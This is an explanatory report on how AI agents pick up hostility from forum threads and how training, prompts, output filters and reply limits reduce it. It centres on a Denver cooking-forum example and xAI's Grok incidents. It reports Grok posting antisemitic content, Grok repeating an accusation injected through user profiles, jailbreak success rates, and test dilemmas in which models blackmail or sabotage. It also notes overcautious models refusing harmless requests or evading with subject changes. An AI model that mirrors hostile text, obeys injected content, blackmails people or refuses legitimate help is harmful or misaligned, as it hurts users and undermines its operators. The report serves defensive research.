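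The newcomer's question is like the meeting task, because a form with a few fixed fields can hold everything needed to answer it. Many forum posts are more like bug reports. If the woman in Denver describes her pot, her stove and three failed attempts, a form is likely to leave out the detail that explains the problem.

A reply written from a form may also seem unresponsive to what people wrote. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues discuss a medical chatbot that explains a diagnosis without seeing anything the patient wrote, and they note that it can't react to what was said. If someone has just threatened the woman in Denver, a cheerful paragraph about air pressure would look callous. The software could add a fixed sentence saying that moderators are reviewing the thread, but it couldn't answer her if she asked whether she had done something wrong.

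Some agents can't work from a form. A counterspeech model has to know what the hateful message claims and whom it attacks, and a list of categories gives it little to rebut. A form suits customer service better because it can record the order number, the fault and the refund an angry customer wants. But if it has no place for the customer's explanation of why a replacement part doesn't fit, the agent may repeat a standard reply that the customer has already rejected twice.

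Quarantine also takes more work to build. It needs at least two models, and Jacob and colleagues had to test their form for bug reports at length before settling on it. Willison called his own design "pretty bad" because it makes assistants more complicated and less pleasant to use.

The operator of a public forum could use quarantine for the questions that fit the form. When the reader chooses "other", the software could give the replying model a cleaned copy of the parent post without the thread above it. That would bring back some risk, but only for posts that need to be read in full. If the reader has also marked a possible threat, the software could leave the reply to a person.

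## Can a model be trained to stay civil in hostile company?

Cleaning and quarantine keep hostile text away from the model that replies, but an agent that answers hateful messages or angry customers has to receive some of it. Training can make hostile replies much rarer by changing how the model responds to that text. However, researchers have tested several of the most promising methods only on other problems, and some methods make a model evasive as well as civil.

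### Teaching chatbots what not to say

Removing toxic text from a chatbot's training data can backfire, as *Recipes for Safety in Open-domain Chatbots* (Xu, Ju and colleagues, 2020) explains. Chatbots of that time often copied phrases from the message they were answering, so a model trained without insults might still repeat a user's. It would also receive plenty of them, because people swear far more at chatbots than at each other. In a 2015 study cited in the paper, conversations with the chatbot Cleverbot contained almost 30 times as much profanity as conversations between people.

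Xu and colleagues therefore collected hostile conversations by having crowd workers try to goad several bots into offensive replies and mark each reply as safe or unsafe. This produced 5,784 conversations with 78,874 messages. About 40% of the messages were offensive, and the bots wrote a third of those. Since people and bots took turns, roughly a quarter of the bots' messages were offensive.

A classifier trained on such data can then be used to improve a chatbot's training examples. If the classifier flagged either the last message or the reply in an example, the researchers replaced the reply with a safe one, such as a change of subject. In one example, somebody writes that they hate everyone, and the original reply is "I accept that I hate you too." The researchers replaced it with a suggestion to talk about Party City, a chain of party shops. A 2.7-billion-parameter chatbot trained on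 the altered examples was safer than existing chatbots and about as engaging, and it didn't need the classifier when in use.

A model can also learn directly from bad replies. Adolphs, Gao and colleagues (2022), in *The Cringe Loss*, developed a method that goes through a bad reply token by token. At each step, the software picks an alternative from the tokens that the model itself considers likely. Training then lowers the score of the bad token compared with the alternative:

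loss = log(1 + e^(s_bad − s_alt))

Here s is the raw score the model gives a token before turning scores into probabilities. Suppose that after "95 °C" the model gives "genius" a score of 2 and "because" a score of 1. The loss is log(1 + e¹) ≈ 1.31. If training lowers "genius" to −1 and raises "because" to 2, the loss falls to about 0.05. The method treats every token of a bad reply as bad, including the correct temperature, so the model also needs ordinary training on good replies to retain the correct content.

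After one round of this training, the model writes its own replies to the training prompts, a classifier labels them good or bad, and training starts again with those replies added to the data. Adolphs and colleagues tested the method on a 400-million-parameter version of the chatbot BlenderBot, using toxic Wikipedia comments as prompts. The share of safe replies rose from 59.4% to 94.5% after one round and to 99.9% with repeated rounds. The model's replies in friendly conversations overlapped slightly more with human replies than before, so the training doesn't seem to have harmed its ordinary conversation.

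The 99.9% figure is inflated because the same classifier labelled replies during training and scored them afterwards. The method also did well in a separate check with Perspective, so the improvement is real, but neither tool measures whether a reply makes sense. For example, the trained model replied to a comment hoping that some people would die by saying it was sorry to hear that and asking about hobbies. Its reply to another toxic comment mentioned having a cat.

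### Choosing between two replies

Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, gives the model two replies to the same text and trains it to favour one of them. For the Denver thread, a training pair could look like this:

| Part of the pair | Text |
|---|---|
| Thread (T) | The woman's post, the three insults and the newcomer's question |
| Preferred reply (c) | "About 95 °C, because air pressure is lower there." |
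| Rejected reply (h) | "95 °C, genius, as anybody who finished school knows." |

The loss for this pair is:

loss = −log σ(β × [log(π(c | T) / π₀(c | T)) − log(π(h | T) / π₀(h | T))])

π(c | T) is the probability that the model now gives the civil reply after reading the thread, and π₀(c | T) is the probability it gave that reply before DPO. The function σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ) turns any number into one between 0 and 1. A larger β generally keeps the model closer to its original behaviour.

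At the start of training, the new and old probabilities are equal, so both logarithms are zero and the loss is −log 0.5 ≈ 0.69. Suppose training makes the civil reply twice as likely and the hostile one a tenth as likely. The part in square brackets becomes log 2 + log 10 ≈ 3.0. With β at 0.1, the value Wang and colleagues used, the loss falls to −log σ(0.3) ≈ 0.55.

The loss depends only on the relative change between the two replies, so it would also decrease if both became less likely, as long as the hostile one's probability fell further. Some other reply would then become more likely, and nothing in this pair determines whether that reply is civil.

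Wang and colleagues built each training pair from two matching runs, one with a hostile message and one without. The preferred reply was the one an agent wrote in the run without the message, and the rejected reply was the one it wrote at the same point in the other run. They kept about 4,000 pairs in which the rejected reply was clearly more toxic. In training, they placed both replies after the hostile thread. If each reply had followed its own thread, the model would only have learned to keep being civil in civil threads and sometimes hostile in hostile ones.

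A drawback of this design is that the agent wrote the preferred reply for a different conversation. If the neutral run contained a friendly remark about altitude, the reply might thank someone for it. Training the model to give that reply to an insult could teach it to ignore what others in the thread wrote.

On Llama 3.1 8B, DPO alone roughly halved the average shift in toxicity, but the top 5% of replies still scored 0.78 or more. The training seems to have made hostile replies rarer but not much milder, which could explain both results. If a hostile reply scores about 0.9 and a civil one about zero, the original average shift of 0.130 means that about 14 in 100 replies were hostile. Halving that leaves about 7 in 100, so the top 5% would still be hostile.

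The worst replies may well survive training, too. The model learns from the average over all pairs, so a kind of abuse that appears in three pairs out of 4,000 has little influence. A threat counts no more than a sneer if each is the rejected reply in its pair. Training lowers the probability of hostile replies but never to zero, and an agent that posts thousands of times will eventually produce some of the unlikely ones.

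### Answering as if the insults weren't there

Consistency training teaches a model to give the same answer whether or not its context contains something that shouldn't matter. In a simple version described by Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025) in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, the model first answers a prompt without distracting text. The researchers then add the distracting text and train the model to give its earlier answer. Because the model produces the answers itself, nobody has to write ideal replies or update them whenever the developer's guidelines change.

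The method seems well suited to reducing contagion. The clean version of the Denver thread would replace the insults with civil comments of similar content, and the model would learn to give the newcomer the same answer in both versions.

But Irpan and colleagues studied sycophancy and jailbreaks, not hostile threads, so this use is an extrapolation. For sycophancy, they used questions in which the user said they preferred a wrong answer. In the jailbreaks, text around a harmful request tricks a model into fulfilling it. The researchers trained four Gemma models and Gemini 2.5 Flash. On one set of jailbreaks, the share of successful attacks on Gemini fell from 67.8% to 2.9%. The training also made the models less sycophantic without lowering their scores on a general knowledge test.

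The best evidence that consistency training works for hostile threads comes from Wang and colleagues, although they don't call their method that. Irpan and colleagues also tried what they describe as a variant of their method, using DPO to train the model to prefer its answer to the clean prompt over its answer to the altered one. Wang and colleagues built their pairs in almost the same way. It is hard to predict which variant would suit hostile threads better. DPO was the most effective method against sycophancy on the smallest Gemma model but the least effective on Gemini. Against jailbreaks, it often matched or beat simple consistency training, but it made models refuse more harmless requests.

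A hostile thread also differs from a jailbreak because the hostile text may matter to the reply. The threat about the woman's building, for example, should change what the agent writes. A model trained to ignore everything unpleasant might answer the question about boiling water and leave the threat unmentioned. Irpan and colleagues warn that their models could learn to ignore too much, and that a model that already answers badly would learn to do so every time. The two versions in each training pair for a forum would therefore have to differ only in the insults, with threats, false claims and complaints kept in both.

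### Short threads can flatter a trained model

Under Bigelow and colleagues' account, training could protect a model by lowering the starting odds of a hostile reply or by making each hostile comment count for less. The table extends the earlier invented example, in which the starting odds are 99 to 1 in favour of a civil reply and each hostile comment counts for 3 to 1 against it. There, the first change raises the starting odds of a civil reply to 9,999 to 1, and the second reduces the weight of each hostile comment to 1.2 to 1.

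| Hostile comments | Before training | Lower starting odds | Weaker influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 45% | 0.8% | 2% |
| 8 | 99% | 40% | 4% |
| 12 | over 99% | 98% | 8% |

Lower starting odds would look like the better protection in a test with four hostile comments, but the worse one in a test with eight or twelve. Consistency training aims to weaken the hostile text's influence, but it may not do so in threads much longer than those used in training. Wang and colleagues tested DPO only in short threads, so their results don't show which kind of protection the model gained. An operator whose agent replies in long quarrels should test it in threads of several lengths.

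### Does good character carry over to hostile threads?

Developers can't write training examples for every kind of quarrel, so they can try to give a model general values and a stable character, in the hope that it will behave well in situations its training didn't cover.

In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic tested models, mainly Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Haiku 4.5, on fictional dilemmas in which a model could reach a goal by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing a person for a crime. Sonnet 4 behaved badly in 22% of these tests. Training it on thousands of similar dilemmas in which an assistant behaved well lowered the rate only to 15%. When the assistant in the examples also reasoned about its values, the rate fell to about 3%.

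The most efficient training data looked quite different from the tests. In these examples, a user described an ethical problem of their own and the model gave thoughtful advice. This data matched the best result from the larger sets of dilemmas with about one twenty-eighth as much text, and the model trained on it also did better in a broader check of its behaviour. In the last step of preparing the data, Claude rewrote each answer to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why. Without that step, the rate of bad behaviour was 19% instead of about 1%.

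Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on documents about the constitution and on stories about AIs that behave well. Training on a large set of these lowered the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. About 12,000 further stories showed an AI with good "mental health", such as one that set boundaries or stayed calm in difficult conversations. Adding them reduced bad behaviour by a further factor of 1.3 to 3. The researchers are unsure whether the psychological skills mattered or whether any stories about kind and ethical AIs would have worked.

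Staying calm in difficult conversations is close to what an agent in a hostile thread needs, but the tests measured blackmail and sabotage, not tone. A model can refuse to blackmail someone by weighing its options and choosing a better one, but its tone depends on hundreds of small word choices, so it could decide correctly what to do and still sound curt. The results make it more plausible that character training protects an agent from hostile threads, but they don't show that it does.

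Sonnet 4 behaved worse in one of the dilemmas when the AI in the story had a name other than Claude. Kutasov and colleagues think the new name made the model stick less closely to the character it had learned. A forum that gives its agent a new name and personality might make it less civil in the same way, so the operator should test the agent under the name it will use.

Lindsey (2026) is more pessimistic. *Interpretability team priorities update*, written in December for the Anthropic team that studies the inner workings of models, reports that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This suggests that the civility an agent learns in private chats with angry users may not extend to public quarrels between strangers. It doesn't suggest that current models will turn hostile there, because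 a model whose training fails to carry over behaves as it would have without that training, and that behaviour may already be civil.

The two accounts conflict less than they seem to. Kutasov and colleagues also found that training on dilemmas like those in the test could improve the test score without improving behaviour in other checks. Whether training carries over seems to depend on what the examples have in common. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents about the models' intended behaviour before the usual alignment training. They found that two models with identical alignment training could take on different values, depending on what those documents contained. A model trained on polite replies to hostile comments could likewise learn to stay calm while disagreeing, or never to disagree with anyone. Documents that explain the purpose of the replies might make the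 better lesson more likely.

Training seems to carry over to new settings more reliably when researchers can measure a failure well. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 invent training methods for ten known failures, including deception, sycophancy and jailbreaks. The best methods also worked on a test that the agents had not used, in longer conversations, and on models up to 4.7 times larger. These methods outperformed those from 28 experienced researchers who had up to eight hours each.

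Contagion may be a good candidate for this approach, since paired threads give a clear measure of it. But an agent that tries thousands of changes to lower a toxicity score will also find kinds of hostility the classifier misses, such as sarcasm. A fair test would keep some kinds of hostility out of the training. For example, a developer could train on crude insults about politics, test on sarcasm about cooking, and have human raters judge the replies.

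### Changing the model from the inside

Researchers can also change a model's activations directly. In the simplest form, called steering, they average the activations for hostile replies and for civil ones and take the difference, v. While the model writes, the software subtracts some of it:

new activations = old activations − λv

The strength λ must be large enough to prevent hostile replies but small enough not to disrupt the model's other computations, which would lower the quality of its replies. The direction v may represent hostility as a subject as well as a tone, in which case subtracting it could make the model worse at recognizing or describing a threat.

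Removing toxicity in this way dates back to at least 2019, when a method called Plug and Play used a small classifier to adjust a model's activations as it wrote. Xu and colleagues note that it was slow and didn't necessarily work better than attaching labels to the training examples. Recent detoxification work is more selective. Wang and colleagues cite Goyal and colleagues (2025), who used sparse autoencoders, which break activations down into simpler features. Wang and colleagues also cite CausalDetox (2026), which intervenes only on selected attention heads, the parts of a model that carry information from one token to another.

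Irpan and colleagues studied sycophancy and jailbreaks, not toxicity. They recorded Gemma 2 2B's activations on a clean question, then inserted them while the model read the same question with a user's wrong suggestion added. The model resisted the suggestion 86% of the time, compared with 49% normally. Inserting the activations at a single layer raised the rate only to 65%, so the suggestion seems to affect the model's processing in many places.

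Inserting activations isn't practical for an operator, who would need a clean copy of the prompt and could use that instead. The researchers therefore trained models to produce the clean activations themselves. They compared activations only at the end of the prompt, where both versions had the same words, because training on the whole prompt gave erratic results. In the Denver thread, the shared ending would be the newcomer's question. The model would learn to process that question the same way whatever came before it, but might still be able to use the threat when writing its reply.

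On Gemini 2.5 Flash, this method stopped fewer jailbreaks than training on replies, but it also led to fewer refusals of harmless requests. The table gives averages over two sets of jailbreaks and two sets of harmless requests that look harmful.

| What the training kept consistent | Successful jailbreaks | Harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|
| Replies | 5.7% | 75.5% |
| Activations | 38.1% | 88.3% |
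| Both | 6.6% | 75.7% |

The figures for harmless requests are rough because the two sets contained only 191 requests. The figures also record only whether the model answered, not how well. Doing both gave almost the same result as training on replies alone, perhaps because training on replies influenced the model much more.

### When civility becomes evasion

A model that refuses one harmless request in four would cause trouble on a forum. The woman in Denver might ask the agent whether the remark about her building counts as a threat and where to report it. Her question quotes the remark, so a model trained too hard to avoid hostile language could refuse to answer. Irpan and colleagues expect that adding examples in which the model answers such requests would solve the problem, but they didn't test this.

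Scolding is another risk, as the Reddit users who found a calm bot condescending showed. Xu and colleagues review studies with different results on how a bot should respond to abuse. In one, people preferred a bot that apologized and sympathized to one that avoided the subject or hit back, for instance by asking whether the person had forgotten to take their medication. In another, changing the subject and addressing the person by name prevented further abuse better than sympathy, confrontation or asking why they had said it. The two studies used different bots and wording, so their results may not conflict.

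These studies examined conversations between a person and a bot, where the abusive person is the only reader. In a public thread, the target of the abuse is reading too. If the agent tells the third commenter it is sorry they feel that way, it sounds as though it is comforting the abuser instead of the target.

The replies that Adolphs and colleagues published have the same weakness, and a toxicity score would not reveal it. Wang and colleagues chose their preferred replies by their lower Detoxify scores, which can teach a model to be milder but not to be firm. A firm reply that quotes an insult in order to object to it could even end up as the rejected one. Developers could correct this with pairs in which both replies are civil but only one does its job:

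| Part of the pair | Text |
|---|---|
| Thread | A commenter denies that altitude matters and mentions the woman's building |
| Preferred reply | "Altitude does matter: water boils at about 95 °C in Denver. Please don't post about where she lives." |
| Rejected reply | "I'm sorry there is tension here. Does anyone have a favourite pasta shape?" |

An evaluation of civility should count evasive replies as well as hostile ones, because a model that always changes the subject would otherwise get a perfect score.

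## What do instructions, output checks and silence achieve?

Many operators can't retrain the model they use, but they can tell it how to behave, check its replies before they appear, and choose which comments it answers. Instructions are the easiest of these measures to use, but a carelessly worded one can make a model copy the hostility in a thread, as xAI found in July 2025.

### Grok's sixteen hours

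X users can bring xAI's chatbot Grok into a public thread by tagging its account. Over the weekend of July 4, 2025, xAI changed the bot's published instructions. In the new version, xAI told Grok to assume that viewpoints from the media were biased and not to avoid "politically incorrect" claims, according to *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (Czopek, 2025).

At about 11 pm Pacific time on July 7, xAI also updated the software that feeds the bot, and the update brought back some old instructions. The next day Grok praised Hitler, called itself "MechaHitler" and repeated an antisemitic meme about Jewish surnames. Some of these posts came after a troll account named Cindy Steinberg had called children killed in a Texas flood "future fascists". When a user asked which historical figure would best deal with the problem, Grok named Hitler.

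The update was live for 16 hours, so until about 3 pm Pacific time (6 pm Eastern). Around then the Grok account disowned the posts. xAI stopped the bot's public replies that evening, although people could still chat with Grok privately, according to Storyboard18's *Elon Musk's xAI apologizes after Grok chatbot posts antisemitic, extremist content*. On July 9 Elon Musk, who owns xAI, wrote that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts" and too eager to please.

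xAI gave a fuller explanation on the night of July 11, which Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes at length. The old code had made Grok "susceptible to existing X user posts", including extremist ones. After experiments in which it removed parts of the instructions, xAI blamed three lines:

- One told Grok that it was "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct".
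- Another read: "Understand the tone, context and language of the post. Reflect that in your response."
- The last told it to reply "just like a human" and to be engaging.

According to xAI, these lines sometimes led Grok to ignore its values to engage the user. The line about tone also made it follow earlier posts in a thread, however hateful, instead of responding responsibly or refusing. xAI removed the old code, reworked the whole system and published the new system prompt.

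Outsiders can't fully check this account. Willison noticed that the line about offending people never appeared in the prompts xAI had previously published. The company had promised to publish its prompts two months earlier, after an unauthorized change made Grok bring up "white genocide" in replies about baseball and taxes.

### Why the case doesn't isolate contagion

On July 8, Grok had hostile posts in its context and an instruction to match them. The table shows two invented patterns, either of which would fit what happened. Each percentage is the share of replies that are hostile.

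| Posts | Instructions | Only the combination does harm | Hostile posts also do harm alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hostile | Match the tone | 20% | 20% |
| Hostile | Nothing about tone | 1% | 10% |
| Civil | Match the tone | 1% | 1% |
| Civil | Nothing about tone | 1% | 1% |

If hostile posts do harm only in combination with the line about tone, removing the line solves the problem. If they also do harm without it, removing the line halves the rate of hostile replies, but a hostile thread still makes a hostile reply ten times as likely. xAI's experiments would have implicated the line in both cases, and its statement gives no rates that would distinguish the two.

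The other blunt instructions and the users' leading questions make the case even harder to interpret. Leading questions can't be the whole explanation, because Grok sometimes made Nazi references unprompted.

The company's statement, as quoted in KOST 103.5's *Musk's Grok AI Chatbot Issues Apology For Antisemitic Posts* (2025), also called the cause "independent of the underlying language model". That is true in the sense that the instructions had changed, not the model. But the model still wrote the posts, and a different model might have refused to write them under the same instructions.

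A larger collection of Grok's replies, *@GrokSet* (Migliarini, Ercevik and colleagues, 2026), has the same limitation. It contains 182,707 threads from March to October 2025. Detoxify flagged 366 of Grok's replies (0.09%) as toxic. Three annotators read all 366 and found two main patterns: users had asked Grok to play a character, or they had sworn and Grok had adopted their tone.

One exchange resembles the Denver thread. A user asked why a dead animal's feet were moving in boiling water, then swore at Grok and used a slur. Grok correctly explained that heat affects muscle proteins, but its reply was full of profanity. The profanity could be contagion, but an instruction to match the user's tone would produce the same reply. The researchers also don't report how often Grok stayed civil with users who swore at it, so we can't calculate a reply risk ratio from their data.

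The 0.09% figure is probably too low. The collection covers July 2025, yet it contains no reply that Detoxify flagged as an attack on an identity group. Migliarini and colleagues warn that X may have deleted the worst replies before they collected the data. They also sampled July more thinly than most other months, and Detoxify may have missed some antisemitic replies.

### Later incidents

Within days of the apology, hostile text also reached Grok through web searches. When users asked the new Grok 4 for its surname, it looked online and found the "MechaHitler" meme. Willison reports that xAI responded with another instruction, for the model to base its responses on its own analysis. An operator who cleans only the thread would miss hostile text that the model finds through a search.

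In August 2026, users got Grok to repeat an unfounded accusation about Musk by putting it in their X profiles, as IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk's AI Chatbot Grok Rants 'ELON MUSK WATCHES CHILD PORN'* (2026) reports. This was prompt injection, but it shows that an agent's context can also include the profiles of the people it answers.

In March 2026, Grok wrote abusive posts because users asked for them, rather than because it was imitating a hostile thread. Harris (2026), in *Grok posts about fatal football disasters 'sickening', says government*, describes a trend of asking Grok for "vulgar" comments, which produced racist posts about Islam and Hinduism. Other requests led to insults about football disasters, including Hillsborough, where 97 people died.

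A Grok system prompt from February 2026 has no line about matching a post's tone. It tells Grok to use the user's language and dialect and not to defend slurs against any group, but it also says that Grok has no restrictions on offensive content. The prompt seems to belong to Grok's chat service, so the bot that replies on X may have different instructions.

### Which instructions invite mirroring?

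An instruction to reflect the tone of a post makes the agent's tone depend on the thread. "Reply like a human" can have the same effect less obviously, because people in a hostile thread are often hostile. Telling the agent to be engaging is also risky, since an insult may well draw more attention than a factual answer. Hostile posts given as examples of style also make replies more hostile, as happened with the simulated X users.

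A safer prompt sets the tone in advance and separates it from language, which an agent does need to match. For the cooking forum, it could say:

> Answer in the language people write in, and keep a friendly, even tone whatever the tone of the thread. Correct false claims without commenting on the person who made them. If you object to an insult, don't repeat it.

Instructing a model to apologize whenever someone is angry might not help. Zeng, Hasan and He (2026), in *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?*, examined 777,000 English chats and found that users were more likely to be hostile right after the model apologized. This held for 20 of 23 models. However, models mostly apologize after mistakes, so the mistakes may have caused the hostility.

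Bigelow and colleagues treat a thread as evidence about who is speaking. If that is right, a system prompt probably raises the starting odds of a civil speaker, and its protection would weaken as hostile comments accumulate. Repeating the instruction after the thread, just before the model replies, might help because the latest message seems to matter most.

### Tests that change only the instruction

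*Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (Kini, Reddy and colleagues, 2026) kept the toxic text the same and changed the system prompt. It tested Qwen and Llama models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters on 1,200 of the most toxic sentence openings from *RealToxicityPrompts*. One set of system prompts was neutral, and another forbade toxic text even if the user asked for it. The table gives average toxicity scores from Perspective, as percentages.

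| Models | Neutral prompt | Toxic text forbidden | Relative drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary instruction-tuned models | 17.7% | 13.5% | 24% |
| Reasoning models trained with rewards | 31.4% | 20.9% | 33% |
| Reasoning models trained on worked examples | 41.9% | 40.9% | 2% |

Forbidding toxic text helped two of the groups somewhat and hardly affected the third. So an operator can't assume that a prompt which works on one model will work on another, even if the second model is better at maths.

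These figures may understate what an instruction can do in a thread. The user told the model to continue the toxic sentence, so the system prompt had to overcome a direct request, whereas nobody in the Denver thread asks the agent to be rude. But all the models were small. The test also didn't include civil openings, so it doesn't show whether the instruction reduced the effect of the hostile text or just made the models milder in general.

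The wording of the prompt made a large difference in a simulator of online discussions. In *Evaluating Online Moderation Via LLM-Powered Counterfactual Simulations*, Fidone, Passaro and Guidotti (2025) ran their agents on a version of SOLAR-10B without the usual safety restrictions. They tested three prompts and measured how far the toxicity of the agents' posts was from that of real Reddit comments, where 0 is a perfect match. The distance was 1.37 when the prompt didn't mention toxic language, 0.57 when it allowed such language, and 0.07 when it told agents to adjust their toxicity to their input.

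The researchers chose the last prompt for their main experiments. They found a correlation of 0.39 between the toxicity of replies and the toxicity of the posts being answered, which they call contagion. However, the agents' input included the post they were answering, so the prompt may have contained an instruction to match it, much as Grok's prompt did.

Reminders after a toxic post had little effect. When an agent broke the rules, the simulator added a moderator's message to its memory. A standard message changed total toxicity by −6% to +5% across five runs. Messages tailored to the agent by another prompt cut toxicity by 8% to 11% in four runs and made no difference in the fifth. Hashemi and Macy suggest prompting agents to reflect before they post, but leave open whether this reduces harmful posts for long.

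### Checking a reply before it appears

An output check is software that scores each of the model's drafts with a toxicity classifier and posts it to the forum only if the score is below a threshold. The software can discard a rejected draft, send it to a person or ask the model for another. Discarding toxic replies roughly halved the average shift on Llama 3.1 8B in Wang and colleagues' simulated threads.

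An output check catches only what its designer specified. Bloomberg Government's *Musk's xAI Working to Remove Grok's 'Inappropriate' Posts* (2025) reports that during the July incident, xAI announced that it had taken action "to ban hate speech before Grok posts on X". Eight months later, the posts about football disasters still appeared. According to LBC, the Grok account defended the Hillsborough post by arguing that it wasn't hate speech under UK law. A filter built on that definition could work perfectly and still pass a cruel joke about dead fans. But a hate speech filter should have stopped the posts about Islam and Hinduism.

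Asking for a new draft has a less obvious cost. Suppose that 10 of every 100 drafts are hostile, of which 7 contain crude insults and 3 are sarcastic. If the classifier catches every crude insult but no sarcasm, and the software replaces each rejected draft until one passes, the share of hostile replies that appear is:

3 / 93 ≈ 3.2%

The output check cuts hostile replies by two thirds, but all the hostile replies that remain are sarcastic, and there are slightly more sarcastic replies than before. The rejected draft should also be removed from the context. Models seem to have trouble recovering from their own distressed words, so a model that sees its own insult while correcting it may produce another.

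False alarms fall unevenly. Suppose that an agent drafts 1,000 replies in hostile threads. The classifier flags 80 of the 100 hostile ones, 1% of 850 ordinary answers, and half of the 50 replies that quote an insult in order to object to it:

hostile replies stopped: 80

ordinary answers stopped: about 9

objections stopped: 25

Although about 70% of the drafts the check rejects are hostile, it also rejects half of the agent's attempts to defend someone, compared with only 1% of its remarks about pasta. Writing a new draft is better than staying silent in those cases, because the model can object to an insult without quoting it. If a second model reviews flagged drafts, it should judge each reply before seeing the message it answers, since an insult can seem milder next to a worse one.

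Software can also watch for a sudden change across many replies. At the rate Migliarini and colleagues found, a classifier would flag about one Grok reply in 1,000. If each flag were independent, ten or more flags in 1,000 replies would occur by chance about once in ten million. In autumn 2025 Grok wrote an average of about 13,000 replies an hour, according to Mei, Wolfe and colleagues in *Grok in the Wild*. At that volume, a rule with a limit of ten flags in 1,000 replies could stop the bot within five minutes of a failure like the one in July, instead of 16 hours. Real flags come in clusters, so the limit would need adjusting. The rule would also miss calmly worded hatred if the classifier did.

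### Choosing not to reply

Only silence guarantees that an agent won't write a hostile reply. Mei and colleagues found that Grok answered 62% of the posts that tagged it, but that rate doesn't measure restraint, because X also limits how often people can use the bot. The unanswered hostile comments on Moltbook don't show restraint either.

In August 2025 Anthropic gave Claude Opus 4 and Claude Opus 4.1 the ability to end private conversations in its chat apps when a user persists with abuse or harmful requests. The models are supposed to do this only as a last resort, after failed attempts to redirect the user, and not when someone may be in danger. Anthropic introduced the feature mainly out of concern for the possible welfare of its models. Ending a conversation can also limit the hostile text's influence, because a new chat starts with an empty context. However, a user who edits an earlier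 message and continues from there keeps everything that came before that message.

A forum agent can't end a thread, but it can stop replying. One rule is to answer questions and ignore insults. Another is to limit replies, for example to three per thread. Threads in the Grok collection ran to as many as 4,000 turns, and an agent that answers every remark in such a quarrel keeps adding its own words to the context.

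Limiting the number of hostile comments in a single context is easier to justify than limiting how many hostile threads an agent reads. In experiments by Wang and colleagues, several hostile messages had a stronger effect than one. A limit on threads makes less sense because a model without stored notes carries nothing from one thread to the next. If an agent does keep notes, it's more useful to control what goes into them.

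Cutting off hostile participants reduces toxicity but also removes many harmless posts. When Fidone and colleagues banned each simulated agent after its second toxic post, total toxicity fell by about half, but 45% of all posts disappeared too. The ban scored 0.55 at separating toxic posts from harmless ones, where random guessing would score 0.5. An agent that ignores anyone who has made two rude comments would probably leave many reasonable questions unanswered.

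Handing a thread to a person suits threats and unclear cases, but people can handle only a few. Mei and colleagues counted more than 7.1 million posts that called on Grok in the unusually busy last week of August 2025. Even if only one in 1,000 needed a person, moderators would receive about 1,000 a day. A cooking forum with 200 questions a day could hand over one in twenty, or ten a day.

### Does silence fail the people under attack?

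If an agent avoids every hostile thread, a person whom strangers insulted gets no answer, and neither does a newcomer who asked politely. People who attract more abuse than others would then get less help. Trolls could also keep the agent out of any thread by posting a few insults in it.

The case for also confronting the attacker is weaker. Fidone and colleagues cite a field experiment on social media in which empathetic replies reduced racist hate speech. But in *Taming Toxic Talk*, users who reflected on their comments during a chat with the bot didn't clearly become less toxic afterwards than users who hadn't reflected.

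A public objection may still comfort the target. Mei and colleagues report that users sometimes asked Grok to rebuke someone for hate speech, and it usually did. But few other people would have seen the rebuke. Half of Grok's replies had 20 views or fewer after 48 hours, while the posts that started the threads had a median of more than 39,000 views. People typically called on Grok almost eight hours after a thread began, when most readers had probably moved on.

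The best compromise is probably for the agent to help the target without debating the attacker. It can answer her question, correct a false claim about her and tell her how to report a threat. Removing abuse and punishing attackers are jobs for moderators, who can do more than a chatbot can by expressing disapproval.

### A setup for the Denver thread

An operator could combine these measures with the quarantine form and early cleaning. No study has tested the whole combination, and several parts lack direct evidence.

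| Step | What happens | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Start | The software wakes the agent because the newcomer has tagged it with a question | Untested |
| Reading | A reader model fills in the form: boiling temperature, Denver | Tested on shopping, meetings and software bugs, but not on tone |
| Handover | Any possible threat goes to a moderator with the original comment | Untested |
| Reply | The replying model gets the form and a prompt that fixes its tone | Similar instructions tested on small models that continued toxic sentences |
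| Output check | The software scores the draft, asks for one new draft if necessary, then passes it to a person | Filter tested in simulated threads on Llama 3.1 8B, redrafting untested |
| Notes | The software stores the form and the posted answer, without the quarrel | Cleaning before storage tested in simulated threads on GPT-4o mini |
| Limits | The agent ignores insults and posts at most three replies in the thread | Untested |
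| Emergency stop | All posting stops if flagged drafts suddenly become common | Untested |

For the newcomer's question, the form provides most of the protection against a hostile reply. The prompt and the output check matter more when a question doesn't fit the form and the model has to read a cleaned copy of the parent message. In that case, the operator should use different classifiers for cleaning and checking. If one classifier does both, a veiled dig it misses in the parent message could lead the model to write a similar one that the classifier also misses.

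The newcomer then gets a short, friendly answer. If the third commenter replies that nobody asked a robot, the reader model finds no question, and the software posts nothing. If the woman asks whether a remark about where she lives should worry her, the question goes straight to a moderator, and the agent posts only a fixed message telling her that a moderator has been sent her question.
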